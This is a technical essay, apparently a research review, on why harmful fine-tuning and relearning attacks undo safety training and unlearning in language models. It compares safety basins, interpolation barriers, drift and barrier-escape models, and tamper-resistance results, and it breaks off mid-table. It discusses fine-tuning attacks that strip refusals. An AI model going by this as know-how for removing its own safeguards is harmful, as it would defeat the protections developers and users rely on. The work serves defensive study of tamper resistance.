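Peng and colleagues thought the basin was specific to safety. They tested Llama 2 on algebra, history and foreign policy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while moving its weights in a random direction. The scores changed gradually, with no flat floor or steep wall. In algebra, the model also did well at α = 0.2, some distance from its trained weights.

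Chen and colleagues found basins for every ability they tested in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model of similar size. As they increased the noise in Qwen's weights, its safety score stayed perfect up to a noise level of 0.001, and its scores for maths and general knowledge didn't change until after 0.0015. Coding fits the description less well, because its score slid from 0.88 to 0.74 as the noise rose to 0.004, and then fell to 0.11 at 0.0055.

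They attribute the disagreement to how abilities were scored. They say Peng and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to the answers, which change smoothly with the weights. Chen and colleagues had the model write out an answer and marked it right or wrong. When they switched to probabilities, Qwen's landscape became smooth too.

This explanation is convincing, but it also casts doubt on the safety basin. Peng and colleagues scored refusals as all-or-nothing, so the basin's flat floor and steep wall may result largely from that scoring.

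Chen and colleagues argue that a threshold alone does not explain the basin. When they added noise to Qwen's weights, the model varied the wording of its refusals to a request about hacking but still refused each time, so the noise was strong enough to change the text but not the decision. However, all the refusals they print begin with the same few words and vary only after the model has started to refuse. The first words could still have a threshold that the noise was too weak to cross.

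Both groups found wider basins in larger models. Chen and colleagues found no clear basin in Qwen2.5 0.5B, and found that the 32B model's basin is nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. The extra width is again in random directions, so it doesn't necessarily make a larger model harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests.

### A landscape that barely changes

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, by Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, plots the loss itself instead of the refusal rate. They used gradients to choose two directions and moved the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over a grid of 20 by 20 points. At each point they calculated the loss on 32 examples, and they repeated this for the fine-tuned model. They then compared the curvature of the two surfaces:

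structural difference = (1 − |correlation between the curvatures|) × 100%

The difference was 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for ordinary instructions. In a second pair of plots, for fine-tuning with LoRA, the differences were 12.79% and 71.98%. The landscape was more stable for harmful text both times, but the size of the change depends on the set-up.

Bach and colleagues also compared the losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. In Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 for harmful text and between −0.47 and 0.86 for other data. The 2025 preprint of *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* covers more models and has lower correlations on harmful text for two of them, 0.77 for Mistral and 0.80 for Gemma 2.

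Fine-tuning made the models give harmful responses more often, even though the landscape kept its shape. LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, raised the share of harmful responses from at most 1.4% to between 21% and 26%. Full fine-tuning raised it to 42% in Llama 3.1 and 52% in Llama 2.

Bach and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it, but their measurements may not capture what changed. A correlation stays the same when every example shifts by the same amount, and the average loss on harmful text did fall, from 8.54 to 8.09 in Llama 3.1. They also describe the harmful data as a set of 330 instructions. If the loss covers only the instructions, not the answers, it measures how well the model predicts what a user will ask, which has little to do with whether the model complies.

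Their attempts to repair a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 show how loosely the loss on harmful text is tied to refusals.

| Method | Loss on harmful text | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8.8 | 25.5% |
| Training to raise the loss on harmful text | 25.9 | 24.5% |
| The same, while keeping the loss on useful text low | 44.0 | 22.0% |
| Curvature-aware repair | 15.5 | 3.0% |

Increasing the penalty on harmful text fivefold barely restored the refusals. Lowering the probability of one answer doesn't make a refusal more likely, because the probability can shift to incoherent text or to a harmful answer worded differently. The curvature-aware method raised the loss least and restored the most refusals.

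### Width without height

A safety basin can have steep walls even where the loss on harmful data has no barrier. Suppose the opening word of a refusal scores 4 points higher than that of a compliant answer, and moving the weights a distance α in some direction reduces this lead by 20α points. If the model always writes the higher-scoring word, it refuses when α is below 0.2 and complies when α is above 0.2.

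| α | Lead of the refusal | Probability of refusing | What the model writes | Loss on harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | Refusal | 4.02 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 88% | Refusal | 2.13 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 73% | Refusal | 1.31 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 27% | Compliance | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | −2 | 12% | Compliance | 0.13 |

The attack success rate would stay flat up to α = 0.2 and then jump to 100%. The loss on the harmful fine-tuning data, however, would decrease the whole way.

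The example shows that we can't detect a barrier from the refusal rate, though a real model may still have one. A plot of the loss is better, but only if it uses the attacker's training data and includes the right directions. Bach and colleagues found cliffs in the loss on harmful text along both directions they plotted for Qwen2.5. But cliffs along two directions don't give a minimum height for an energy barrier, because training may go around them.

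Chen and colleagues also widened a basin deliberately, which gives some idea of the effect of width alone. They did this by adding random noise to the weights of a 127-million-parameter model at every step of pretraining. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised the model's loss on web text by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model pretrained normally. Both models learned the Alpaca data at almost the same rate, so the wider basin reduced forgetting without noticeably hindering the new training. The experiment measured loss on ordinary text, not refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about safety training.

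The width of a safety basin still affects how long refusals last if drift or heavy-tailed noise carries the model out of the basin. In both cases, the relevant width is along the fine-tuning gradients, where Yang and colleagues found the basin narrowest. Detecting an energy barrier requires measuring the fine-tuning loss along the paths that training could take. Interpolation barriers are closer to this measurement than safety basins are, because they are at least differences in loss.

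## Loss along the path between two models

The easiest way to look for a barrier between two models is to mix their weights in different proportions and test each mixture. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the interpolation barrier its standard formula:

interpolation barrier = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ · [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

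W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two models, E is the error, and the maximum is over all shares α between 0 and 1. For E, Frankle and colleagues used the percentage of images that a classifier gets wrong. They tried 30 evenly spaced values of α and treated any barrier below 2 percentage points as zero. Later papers often use the loss instead of the error.

"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" tests whether mini-batch noise affects where training ends up. The researchers partly trained an image classifier, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same images in a different random order. When they copied the network before any training, the barrier between the two trained copies was so high that the worst mixtures of their weights did no better than guessing, except in the smallest network. When they copied it late enough in training, there was no barrier.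 For ResNet-20, a small standard classifier, late enough was 3% of the way through training, and for the larger ResNet-50 it was 20%. In the two networks where they checked, training the copies for a full-length run after the split made no difference.

If noise regularly carried networks over barriers late in training, some pairs of copies should have ended up in separate valleys. The experiment therefore suggests that such crossings are rare in ordinary training. Harmful fine-tuning is different because it changes the data, which changes the loss landscape.

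### Where to measure the rise from

The formula works well only if the two models have about the same loss, but on harmful data, a safety-trained model has a much higher loss than its harmfully fine-tuned version. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) handles unequal losses by subtracting a baseline that slopes from one model's loss to the other's. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) measures how far the loss rises above the higher of the two models' losses.

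Suppose the loss on harmful data is 4.0 at the safety-trained model and 0.3 at the fine-tuned one, and that it is 3.9, 3.5 and 2.2 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way between them. The loss never rises, but two of the formulas still give a barrier.

| Baseline | Used by | Barrier in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two models | Frankle and colleagues | 1.85 |
| Sloping line between the two models | Theus and colleagues | 1.35 |
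| Worse of the two models | Cheng and Amiri | 0 |

For harmful fine-tuning, the rise above the worse model is the most useful of these measures, because the run starts at that model. But it can miss a point where the run could get stuck. If the loss falls from 4.0 to 3.0, climbs to 3.4 and then falls to 0.3, it never exceeds its starting value, yet a run that settles at 3.0 may have to climb 0.4 to leave. It is safer to report the largest climb from any point on the line to a later one.

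If the largest climb is zero, no energy barrier separates the two models along the line. But gradient descent doesn't have to follow that line, so a run could still get trapped elsewhere.

A barrier also has to be small compared with the temperature to count as "zero". Frankle and colleagues allow a margin of 2 percentage points, but this is in units of error, so we can't use it to judge whether a barrier is low enough for noise to cross easily.

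### Going around a barrier

A high barrier on the straight line is weaker evidence, because the line is only one possible path and its highest point gives only an upper limit on the energy barrier.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for paths with lower loss using a method that chemists use to study reactions. They placed a chain of points on the straight line between two trained image classifiers and moved each point to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points didn't all collect around the two classifiers. They added points wherever the loss between two neighbours was too high. The highest loss on the resulting path is still only an upper limit on the barrier, since a lower path may exist.

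| Network (trained on CIFAR-10 images) | Average loss at the minima | Highest loss on the path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer network | 0.5428 | 0.6381 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0162 | 0.0324 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 | 6.5 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.9 |

An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on this task, so the increases in loss in the deeper networks are tiny by comparison. Draxler and colleagues conclude that the minima are best seen as parts of one connected region of low loss.

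That conclusion depends on measuring a barrier as a difference in loss. If the noise is proportional to the loss, as Mori and colleagues argue, what matters is the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the minimum, and the deep networks have the higher barriers. If the escape time grows as the tenth power of this ratio, a ratio of 5.9 would multiply it by about 50 million, and the small network's ratio would multiply it by about five. Draxler and colleagues warn that the ratio is hard to interpret when the loss at the minimum is close to zero. This problem is less serious at the start of harmful fine-tuning, because the loss is high there and a small climb is small by either measure.

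Some barriers on the straight line exist only because different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, a network might have two hidden units that each pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If the first unit's input and output weights are both 1 and the second unit's are both −1, the network returns whatever number it receives. Swapping the two units changes all four weights but not what the network does. Halfway between the two versions, however, every weight is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

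Rescaling has a similar effect. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct answer is the input itself. Any weights with w₁w₂ = 1 give zero loss, including (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). Halfway between these two solutions, both weights are 5.05, so the network multiplies its input by about 25.5, and the squared error for an input of 1 is about 600. More extreme weights give a higher barrier, although the curve w₁w₂ = 1 still connects the two solutions at zero loss. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that barriers on the straight line can be unbounded in this way.

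Researchers can remove some of these barriers by rewriting one network to match the other before mixing them. Reordering units is enough for very wide image classifiers, but *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that large barriers remain at ordinary widths. Theus and colleagues also allowed rotations of the activations that pass between layers, and found straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained copies of GPT-2. Such rewriting is relevant to attacks because an attacker can use any weights that make the model comply.

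Some barriers remain on every path, though. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect solutions, but any path between them passes through a point where one weight is zero and the network outputs zero. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) constructs a small network in which two common optimisers, AdamW and Muon, find solutions with a provable barrier between them. In GPT-2, however, the paper reports low-loss curves between models that had a substantial barrier on the straight line.

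### Models that share a checkpoint

Much of this trouble disappears when two models come from the same pretrained checkpoint. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained image classifier on the same new task and found no barrier between them. They did find a barrier between two networks trained on the task from random weights, even when both started from the same ones.

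In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) attributes this partly to pretraining, which fixes the role of each unit. Fine-tuning then adjusts the units without changing their roles, so mixing two fine-tuned models doesn't average units that do different jobs.

Fine-tuned models also tend to stay close together. On clip-art images, the two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart and the two trained from random weights were 822 apart. But on chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, and only the networks trained from random weights had a barrier between them. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain the barrier.

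The distances also suggest how much of the movement was drift. The fine-tuned clip-art networks were each about 157 from the checkpoint and 178 from each other. If noise alone had moved them, they would have gone in unrelated directions and ended up about 222 apart. The measured distances fit a shared movement of about 94 and a separate movement of about 126 for each run, so the runs seem to have combined a common push with a good deal of noise.

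We would expect a safety-trained model and its harmfully fine-tuned version to be connected for the same reason, but these experiments don't prove it, because they compare two fine-tuned models, while an attack goes from the checkpoint to a fine-tuned model. Two fine-tuned models could lie in the same valley even if both had to cross a barrier to get there. Zhao and colleagues also caution that straight-line connections don't always hold outside image recognition, citing language models that lack such a connection and generalise differently.

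Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin more strictly than most. It must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the loss must be nearly constant within it and clearly higher just outside. Without the convexity requirement, almost all minima would belong to a single basin, because they are connected by the curved, low-loss paths that Draxler and colleagues found. A safety basin does not necessarily meet this definition, because its edge is defined by a change in behaviour rather than in loss.

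### Forgotten images that come back

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used interpolation barriers to study why unlearning is so easy to reverse, a problem close to ours. They chose small image classifiers because they could retrain one without certain images, which allowed a clean comparison with a model that had never seen them.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and then applied various unlearning methods to 500 of them. In their main experiment, these were unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Typical pictures would not have tested unlearning, because a classifier labels them correctly whether or not it has trained on them. After unlearning, many of the models classified about half of the 500 correctly, roughly as many as a model retrained without them.

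Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for ten passes through the images the models were supposed to remember. With several methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%, although the fine-tuning data included none of them. The retrained model stayed at just under 50%. The same pattern appeared with a larger network and other image collections. Recovery was somewhat weaker after fine-tuning on images the model had never seen, so familiar data seem to help recovery.

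To explain why some methods held up better, they mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions. SCRUB, one of the methods that fine-tuning easily reversed, had no barrier on the line back to the original. The retrained model and two unlearning methods with some resistance to fine-tuning did have one. They measured accuracy along the line instead of loss, and accuracy can hide a gradual slope for the same reason that refusal rates can. Still, the result fits the idea that unlearning is easy to undo when there is no barrier on the way back to the original model.

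The models with a barrier had generally also moved further from the original, so this comparison can't separate height from distance. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tested methods that aim at one or the other. Their barrier-building method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and unlearned models while keeping it low on the retained images. They compared it with two methods that increase distance:

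- Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by fine-tuning it on the retained images.
- Distance regularisation rewards the model during training for moving away from its original weights.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning created a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and it protected less than either distance method. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance more reliably than the barrier does. Adding connectivity-based fine-tuning to two weaker unlearning methods still made them substantially harder to reverse. TAR, a defence designed to resist tampering, added no resistance in the same test.

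The experiment shows that a high interpolation barrier doesn't guarantee protection, but it doesn't test how well a high energy barrier would work. The method raised the loss at only one point on the straight line, and fine-tuning could go around it, so the energy barrier may have stayed low or even zero. The result is therefore not clear evidence against the metastability account, in which the height of a barrier matters far more than the distance across it.

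It also doesn't show that distance itself protects a model. Adding noise to every weight may destroy what the network learned about the 500 images, leaving nothing for fine-tuning to recover. The retrained model is an extreme case, resisting because it never learned them. A safety-trained language model still has the information it needs to answer harmful requests. Destroying that information with noise could also damage the model's other abilities, since the noise here had a standard deviation of 0.02, and Qwen2.5 7B lost nearly all its coding ability at 0.0055. Even in the image classifiers, the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on new images.

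### Connected ways of forgetting

Cheng and Amiri applied this approach to language models. They mostly looked at paths between two unlearned versions of the same model, testing 16 evenly spaced points on each path. Some paths were straight, and others were curves trained to avoid barriers. On a collection of news and books, two versions that differed only in their random seeds often had a smooth curve between them, along which the model kept its other knowledge without recovering what it had forgotten.

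The barrier depended on how the models were trained to forget. The highest barrier in the forgetting scores averaged 2.2 when both versions saw the examples in a planned order and 8.8 when only one did. Barriers also shrank as the models and the amount of material to forget grew, from 18.1 for a model with 1 billion weights and 1% of the data to zero for one with 8 billion weights and 10%. But the cases with smaller barriers also had worse unlearning, so their barriers may be small because neither version had forgotten much.

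For relearning, the line from the original model to the unlearned one is more relevant. Cheng and Amiri found that the model behaved much like the original over a long stretch of this line, then lost most of the material within a narrow range. It stopped reproducing the text word for word before it lost the underlying knowledge. If the sharp change comes near the unlearned end, an attacker needs to go only a small part of the way back, so the protection is weaker than the full distance between the models suggests.

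They also averaged the weights of several points along a curve between two unlearned models and fine-tuned the result on Wikipedia text. It recovered much less of its forgotten cybersecurity knowledge than a model produced by the standard method did. A path between two unlearned models suggests a wide region in which the knowledge stays hidden. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearning was easy to reverse in connected models, but they studied paths from the unlearned model to the original, which suggest an easy way out of that region.

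Behaviour can change a lot even along a smooth path. Along one curve, the scores for forgetting and for retained knowledge barely moved, while a measure of how much the model leaks about its training data swung between −100 and +100.

### Which weights moved

*Distance Is Not Enough* argues that resistance depends on which weights an unlearning method changes. The gradient for a weight in a linear layer is multiplied by the activity that reaches that weight. If the fine-tuning data produce no activity there, the gradient is zero and fine-tuning doesn't change the weight, so an edit to it survives even without a barrier.

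The forget–retain alignment gap measures how well an unlearning method targets these weights. It first gives each weight two scores:

F = |weight| · (activity on forgotten data) / (activity on retained data)

R = |weight| · (activity on retained data) / (activity on forgotten data)

It then compares these scores with D, the squared change in each weight:

alignment gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosines measure how closely the changes follow each pattern, regardless of their total size. A large gap means that unlearning mainly changed the weights that matter for the forgotten material. Calculating the gap requires running the model on examples of both kinds, but it doesn't require a trial attack.

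In a test on 30 unlearned versions of two Llama 3.2 models, the rank correlation with the amount of knowledge that came back was −0.78 for the gap and −0.36 for distance. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher values always went with less recovery. The test included a pruning method designed to produce a high gap. Without it, the correlation was −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

The gap is less informative in the averages for the model with 1 billion weights. Recall measures how much of the forgotten text the model can still reproduce. The attack trained the model on both forgotten and retained data.

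| Unlearning method | Distance moved | Alignment gap | Recall before attack | Recall after attack | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (changes internal activations) | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| NPO (penalises the old answers) | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| Forget–retain pruning | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

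Both pruning methods, which set chosen weights to zero, resisted the attack much better than the two methods that made small changes throughout the network. But the two groups differ in distance as well as in gap. Within each group, the gap predicts resistance less well. NPO resisted better than RMU despite its lower gap. The two pruning methods left the models about equally useful, and recall rose by nearly the same amount, 0.113 and 0.102, although their gaps differ almost eightfold. A more aggressive version of forget–retain pruning held recall to 0.104 after the attack, but usefulness fell to 0.384, compared with 0.596 for a model retrained without the data.

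The argument about zero gradients applies best when the attacker has only the retained data, because forgotten data activate the edited weights again and the gradient can then restore them. The same problem would arise with refusals, since harmful fine-tuning uses exactly the kind of request that safety training dealt with. A developer therefore can't assume that the attacker's data won't activate the relevant weights. This kind of protection seems more promising against accidental damage from benign fine-tuning.

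### The missing measurement

None of these experiments measures the loss on an attacker's data along the line from a safety-trained language model to its harmfully fine-tuned version. Siddiqui and colleagues plotted the accuracy of image classifiers, and Cheng and Amiri plotted scores for forgetting. Chen and colleagues followed the direction of a harmful fine-tuning run, but they recorded refusals and abilities. Bach and colleagues plotted the loss on harmful text, but along two directions chosen from gradients.

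The measurement would take little compute. With 100 training examples and 30 mixtures, researchers would calculate the loss on 3,000 answers. The loss should cover only the answers, not the requests. Each mixture should be tested on all the examples, so that mini-batch noise doesn't create false bumps in the loss. Researchers should also record where along the line the model stops refusing, because a rise in the loss could protect the refusals only if it comes before that point.

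After a single full-batch step of plain gradient descent, the loss starts by falling along the line between the two models. The step moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient and η the learning rate, so the loss at first changes along the line at a rate of −η|g|², which is negative unless g is zero. A longer run can bend away from its first step, but the initial rate is still the dot product of the starting gradient and the run's total movement. If that is negative, the loss falls at first, although it could rise later.

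If the loss fell all the way to the harmful model, Arrhenius' law would not explain why the refusals lasted as long as they did. If it rose along the way, the next step would be to search for a lower path with the method of Draxler and colleagues. That is harder for a large model, because every point on the path is a complete set of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, ten points take up 140 gigabytes. Restricting the path to the small additions that LoRA trains would avoid most of this storage, but could miss lower paths elsewhere.

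The test would need to cover several harmful datasets and some harmless ones, with a few random seeds for each, because each fine-tuning dataset has its own loss. Running it on both an ordinary safety-trained model and one built to resist tampering would show whether the tamper-resistance training had created a rise in loss along the path or only a longer descent.

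## Fine-tuning runs that undo safety training

Another way to look for a barrier in a full-size model is to lower the learning rate and count how many more steps fine-tuning takes to undo safety training. The number of steps should grow in proportion to the cut in learning rate if the weights simply drift, but by much more if noise has to carry them over a barrier.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a sweep that they ran to compare defences but that also lets us compare the two. They took versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from which various unlearning methods, including ELM, had removed knowledge of hazardous biology. They retrained each version at five learning rates and counted the steps until it answered more than 60% of the questions in a multiple-choice test correctly. They also counted the steps of harmful fine-tuning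 until a Llama 3.1 8B model's score passed 60%. The table gives average steps over three random seeds.

| Learning rate (lowest = 1) | Relearning after ELM | Same training, no unlearning | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 93 | 293 |
| 5 | 33 | 30 | 96 |
| 8 | 30 | 20 | 76 |
| 10 | 23 | 20 | 63 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

### Arrhenius' law against drift

If temperature is proportional to the learning rate, Arrhenius' law makes the logarithm of the number of steps a straight line when plotted against one divided by the rate. On that scale the 10× rate sits at 0.1, the 5× rate at 0.2 and the lowest rate at 1. The lowest rate is therefore eight times as far from the 5× point as the 5× point is from the 10× point, and a line through those two ELM points predicts

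33 × (33/23)⁸ ≈ 590 steps

at the lowest rate. With drift, the weights have a fixed distance to cover, so a tenth of the rate should take ten times the steps, or about 230. The model needed 120.

| | Measured at the lowest rate | Drift | Arrhenius' law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 120 | 230 | 590 |
| ELM, second sweep | 120 | 260 | 220 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 293 | 630 | 2,800 |

The Arrhenius prediction is very sensitive to measurement error because it depends on the eighth power of the ratio between the step counts at 5× and 10×. The counts are consistent with Rosati and colleagues having tested the model only every ten steps, so each has an error of about ±5. If the true values were 38 and 18, the line would predict 15,000 steps, and if both were 28, it would predict 28. In the second ELM sweep, the count at 10× was 26 instead of 23, which alone lowered the prediction to 220.

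The optimiser is also a problem, because the runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for which the scatter of the weights may grow with the square of the learning rate. If it does, the prediction from the same two points becomes more than three million steps.

The line also leaves out the prefactor. A lower learning rate makes each step cover less time, so halving the rate should at least double the number of steps, even if the barrier is very low. From 10× to 5×, the ELM count rose by only 43%, which, taken literally, gives a negative barrier.

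Something other than a barrier must be flattening the curve at high rates. A start-up delay, meaning a fixed number of extra steps at every rate, would have this effect. Such a delay could arise because Adam averages gradients over many steps, large steps may overshoot, and testing only every ten steps rounds short runs up. A formula of 17 steps plus 103 divided by the relative rate, fitted to the lowest and highest rates, gives 38, 30 and 27 steps for the three rates in between. The measured counts are 33, 30 and 23, so drift with a start-up delay describes the ELM sweep well.

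The model that never went through unlearning serves as a control. It started at 48% on the test, compared with 20% for the ELM model, but its step counts fall in much the same way as the learning rate rises. So any changes unlearning made to the landscape probably explain little of the shape of the ELM curve. At the lowest learning rate, ELM delayed the attacker by only 27 steps.

The harmful fine-tuning column matters because relearning facts is different from ceasing to refuse. Arrhenius' law gives an estimate that is nearly ten times too high for the harmful fine-tuning run and about two times too high for drift.

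### Runs that finish together

The scatter between runs gives a cleaner test. If one barrier held the model, the finishing times should vary about as much as their average. At the lowest rate, all three ELM runs passed 60% at the same test, so they finished within ten steps of each other. For exponentially distributed times with a mean of 120, the chance of that is

(1 − e^(−10/120))² ≈ 0.6%

The three harmful fine-tuning runs at the lowest rate took 293 ± 11 steps. Three seeds is a small sample, but the exponential distribution is so broad that the chance of such close agreement is also less than 1%.

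The test makes a single barrier between the unlearned model and the recovered one unlikely, but it can't exclude many small barriers. If the answer to each question came back through its own escape, the random delays would largely average out over the whole test.

Some of the other unlearning methods do show wide scatter. For GradDiff, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted material while preserving the rest, Rosati and colleagues report 223 ± 248 steps at the 5× rate. Those figures fit two runs that finished after about 80 steps and one that had not finished when training stopped at 510. Either escape over a barrier or an unstable run would look like this, and three seeds are too few to distinguish between them.

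ELM was also unusually easy to reverse. At the lowest learning rate, seven of the nine methods tested did not reach 60% within 510 steps. For five of those seven, a drift model extrapolated from the step count at the 10× rate predicts 300 to 430 steps, while Arrhenius lines predict 400 to 5,000. The step counts alone therefore favour a barrier for these five methods.

By step 510, however, the score of the model unlearned with RMU had risen from 26% to 56%, and that of the model unlearned with NPO from 28% to 51%. For all five models, scores varied by less than five percentage points between seeds. If each run had to cross a single barrier, some would have recovered by then and others would not. Instead, all had partly recovered, which looks like slow learning. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn below roughly the lowest learning rate in the sweep, because the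 updates become numerically ineffective. This would slow a run more than the rule for drift allows, even without a barrier.

### Pretraining as the resting state

If the new data push the model out of its safe state, we still need to explain why so little data is enough. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the elasticity account, in which pretraining behaviour is the stable state and safety training moves the model only slightly away from it.

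Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts a text well can also store it compactly, so training on several datasets amounts to sharing limited storage between them. They prove that training on a small new dataset changes the model's fit to each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to the older dataset's size. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data changes about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer one further.

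The theorem describes how the optimum shifts for a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data. It doesn't predict how many steps a fine-tuning run needs, because it contains no learning rate, noise or barrier.

Their experiments are more relevant. In one, they fine-tuned a base model on a dataset in three parts and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones (forward) and later copies on answers written by earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, by 0.0002 to 0.096.

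The loss depends on the answers as well as on the model, so it could be higher going forward even without the resistance to alignment that Ji and colleagues infer from this result. If the later copies wrote more varied answers, those answers would be harder for any model to predict.

In a second experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. The same pattern appeared when models were trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

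A single barrier should produce the opposite shape, a plateau followed by a collapse. But the smallest unsafe dataset had 100 examples, so the experiment could not have detected a plateau that ended before that point.

Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the initial drop was faster in the larger ones. It was also faster in copies of TinyLlama saved later in pretraining, after 3 trillion tokens of text instead of 2 trillion. The TinyLlama result supports elasticity most directly, because the model's size stays fixed. But a later copy has had more training steps as well as more data, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

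### A rebound in both directions

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reproduced the rebound in newer base models. These models returned quickly to their starting behaviour however long the first stage of training had lasted, whereas Ji and colleagues found a faster return after more training. The effect also worked in reverse, with models that had become broadly misaligned through narrow training recovering after a few steps on harmless data.

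Huang and colleagues explain this without referring to pretraining data at all. Let a be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest version of their theory, each training step changes a in proportion to

a(1 − a) · [−a·N₊ + (1 − a)·N₋ + D]

N₊ measures how narrow the model's aligned answers are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next words, so it equals 1 if aligned answers always continue with the same word and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten words. N₋ is the same measure for non-aligned answers, and D is the push from the training data. Huang and colleagues call the other two terms the rebound force.

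For a model that gives aligned answers 90% of the time, with N₋ at 0.1, the rebound force is −0.89 if all its refusals start with the same word. If they start in ten equally likely ways, the force is −0.08, about eleven times weaker. A model that has learned one stock refusal should therefore lose it faster than one whose refusals vary.

To test this, Huang and colleagues built four safety datasets that ranged from one fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets started out equally safe but lost their safety faster, whether they were fine-tuned on harmful data or on Alpaca. The result fits their theory but doesn't rule out a barrier, because narrow data may also create a sharper minimum, which the model escapes sooner under noise. They did not measure the forces directly, and they used base models with brief safety training, which may differ from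 a developer's full procedure.

Their final experiment shows that a model can retain effects of training that no longer appear in its behaviour. They trained models towards one behaviour, reversed that behaviour until the score was back near its original level, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models relearned. Models with nearly the same score relearned at different speeds, so some effect of the first stage had survived in the weights.

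Elasticity alone doesn't predict this trace, because a model pulled back to its pretraining behaviour should behave like one that never departed from it. Huang and colleagues relate the trace to a known effect in linear models, where later training leaves the weights unchanged along some directions. The squared loss of a linear model is shaped like a bowl or trough, without barriers, so a barrier isn't needed to explain the trace.

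### Sudden change and lasting traces

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites several studies of fine-tuning in which models stay stable for a few steps and then fail quickly. Both escape and drift can produce this pattern.

The factor a(1 − a) in Huang and colleagues' formula is another reason drift can look sudden. It is 0.0099 when 99% of answers are aligned and 0.25 when 50% are. If the bracket stays constant, the same training step changes behaviour about 25 times as much in the middle of the transition as at the start. A constant push on the scores therefore produces a plateau, a fast drop and another plateau.

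Hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history, would be better evidence for a barrier. If two runs end under identical conditions but stay in different states, a barrier may separate them. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) looked for hysteresis in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. A setting called β controls the trade-off between fitting these preferences and staying close to the original model.

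One set of runs used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Another used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. Pollanen repeated both with five seeds and compared scores on short tests of logic, answer format and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's false claims). A positive score means the model preferred the correct answer.

| Test | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
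|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

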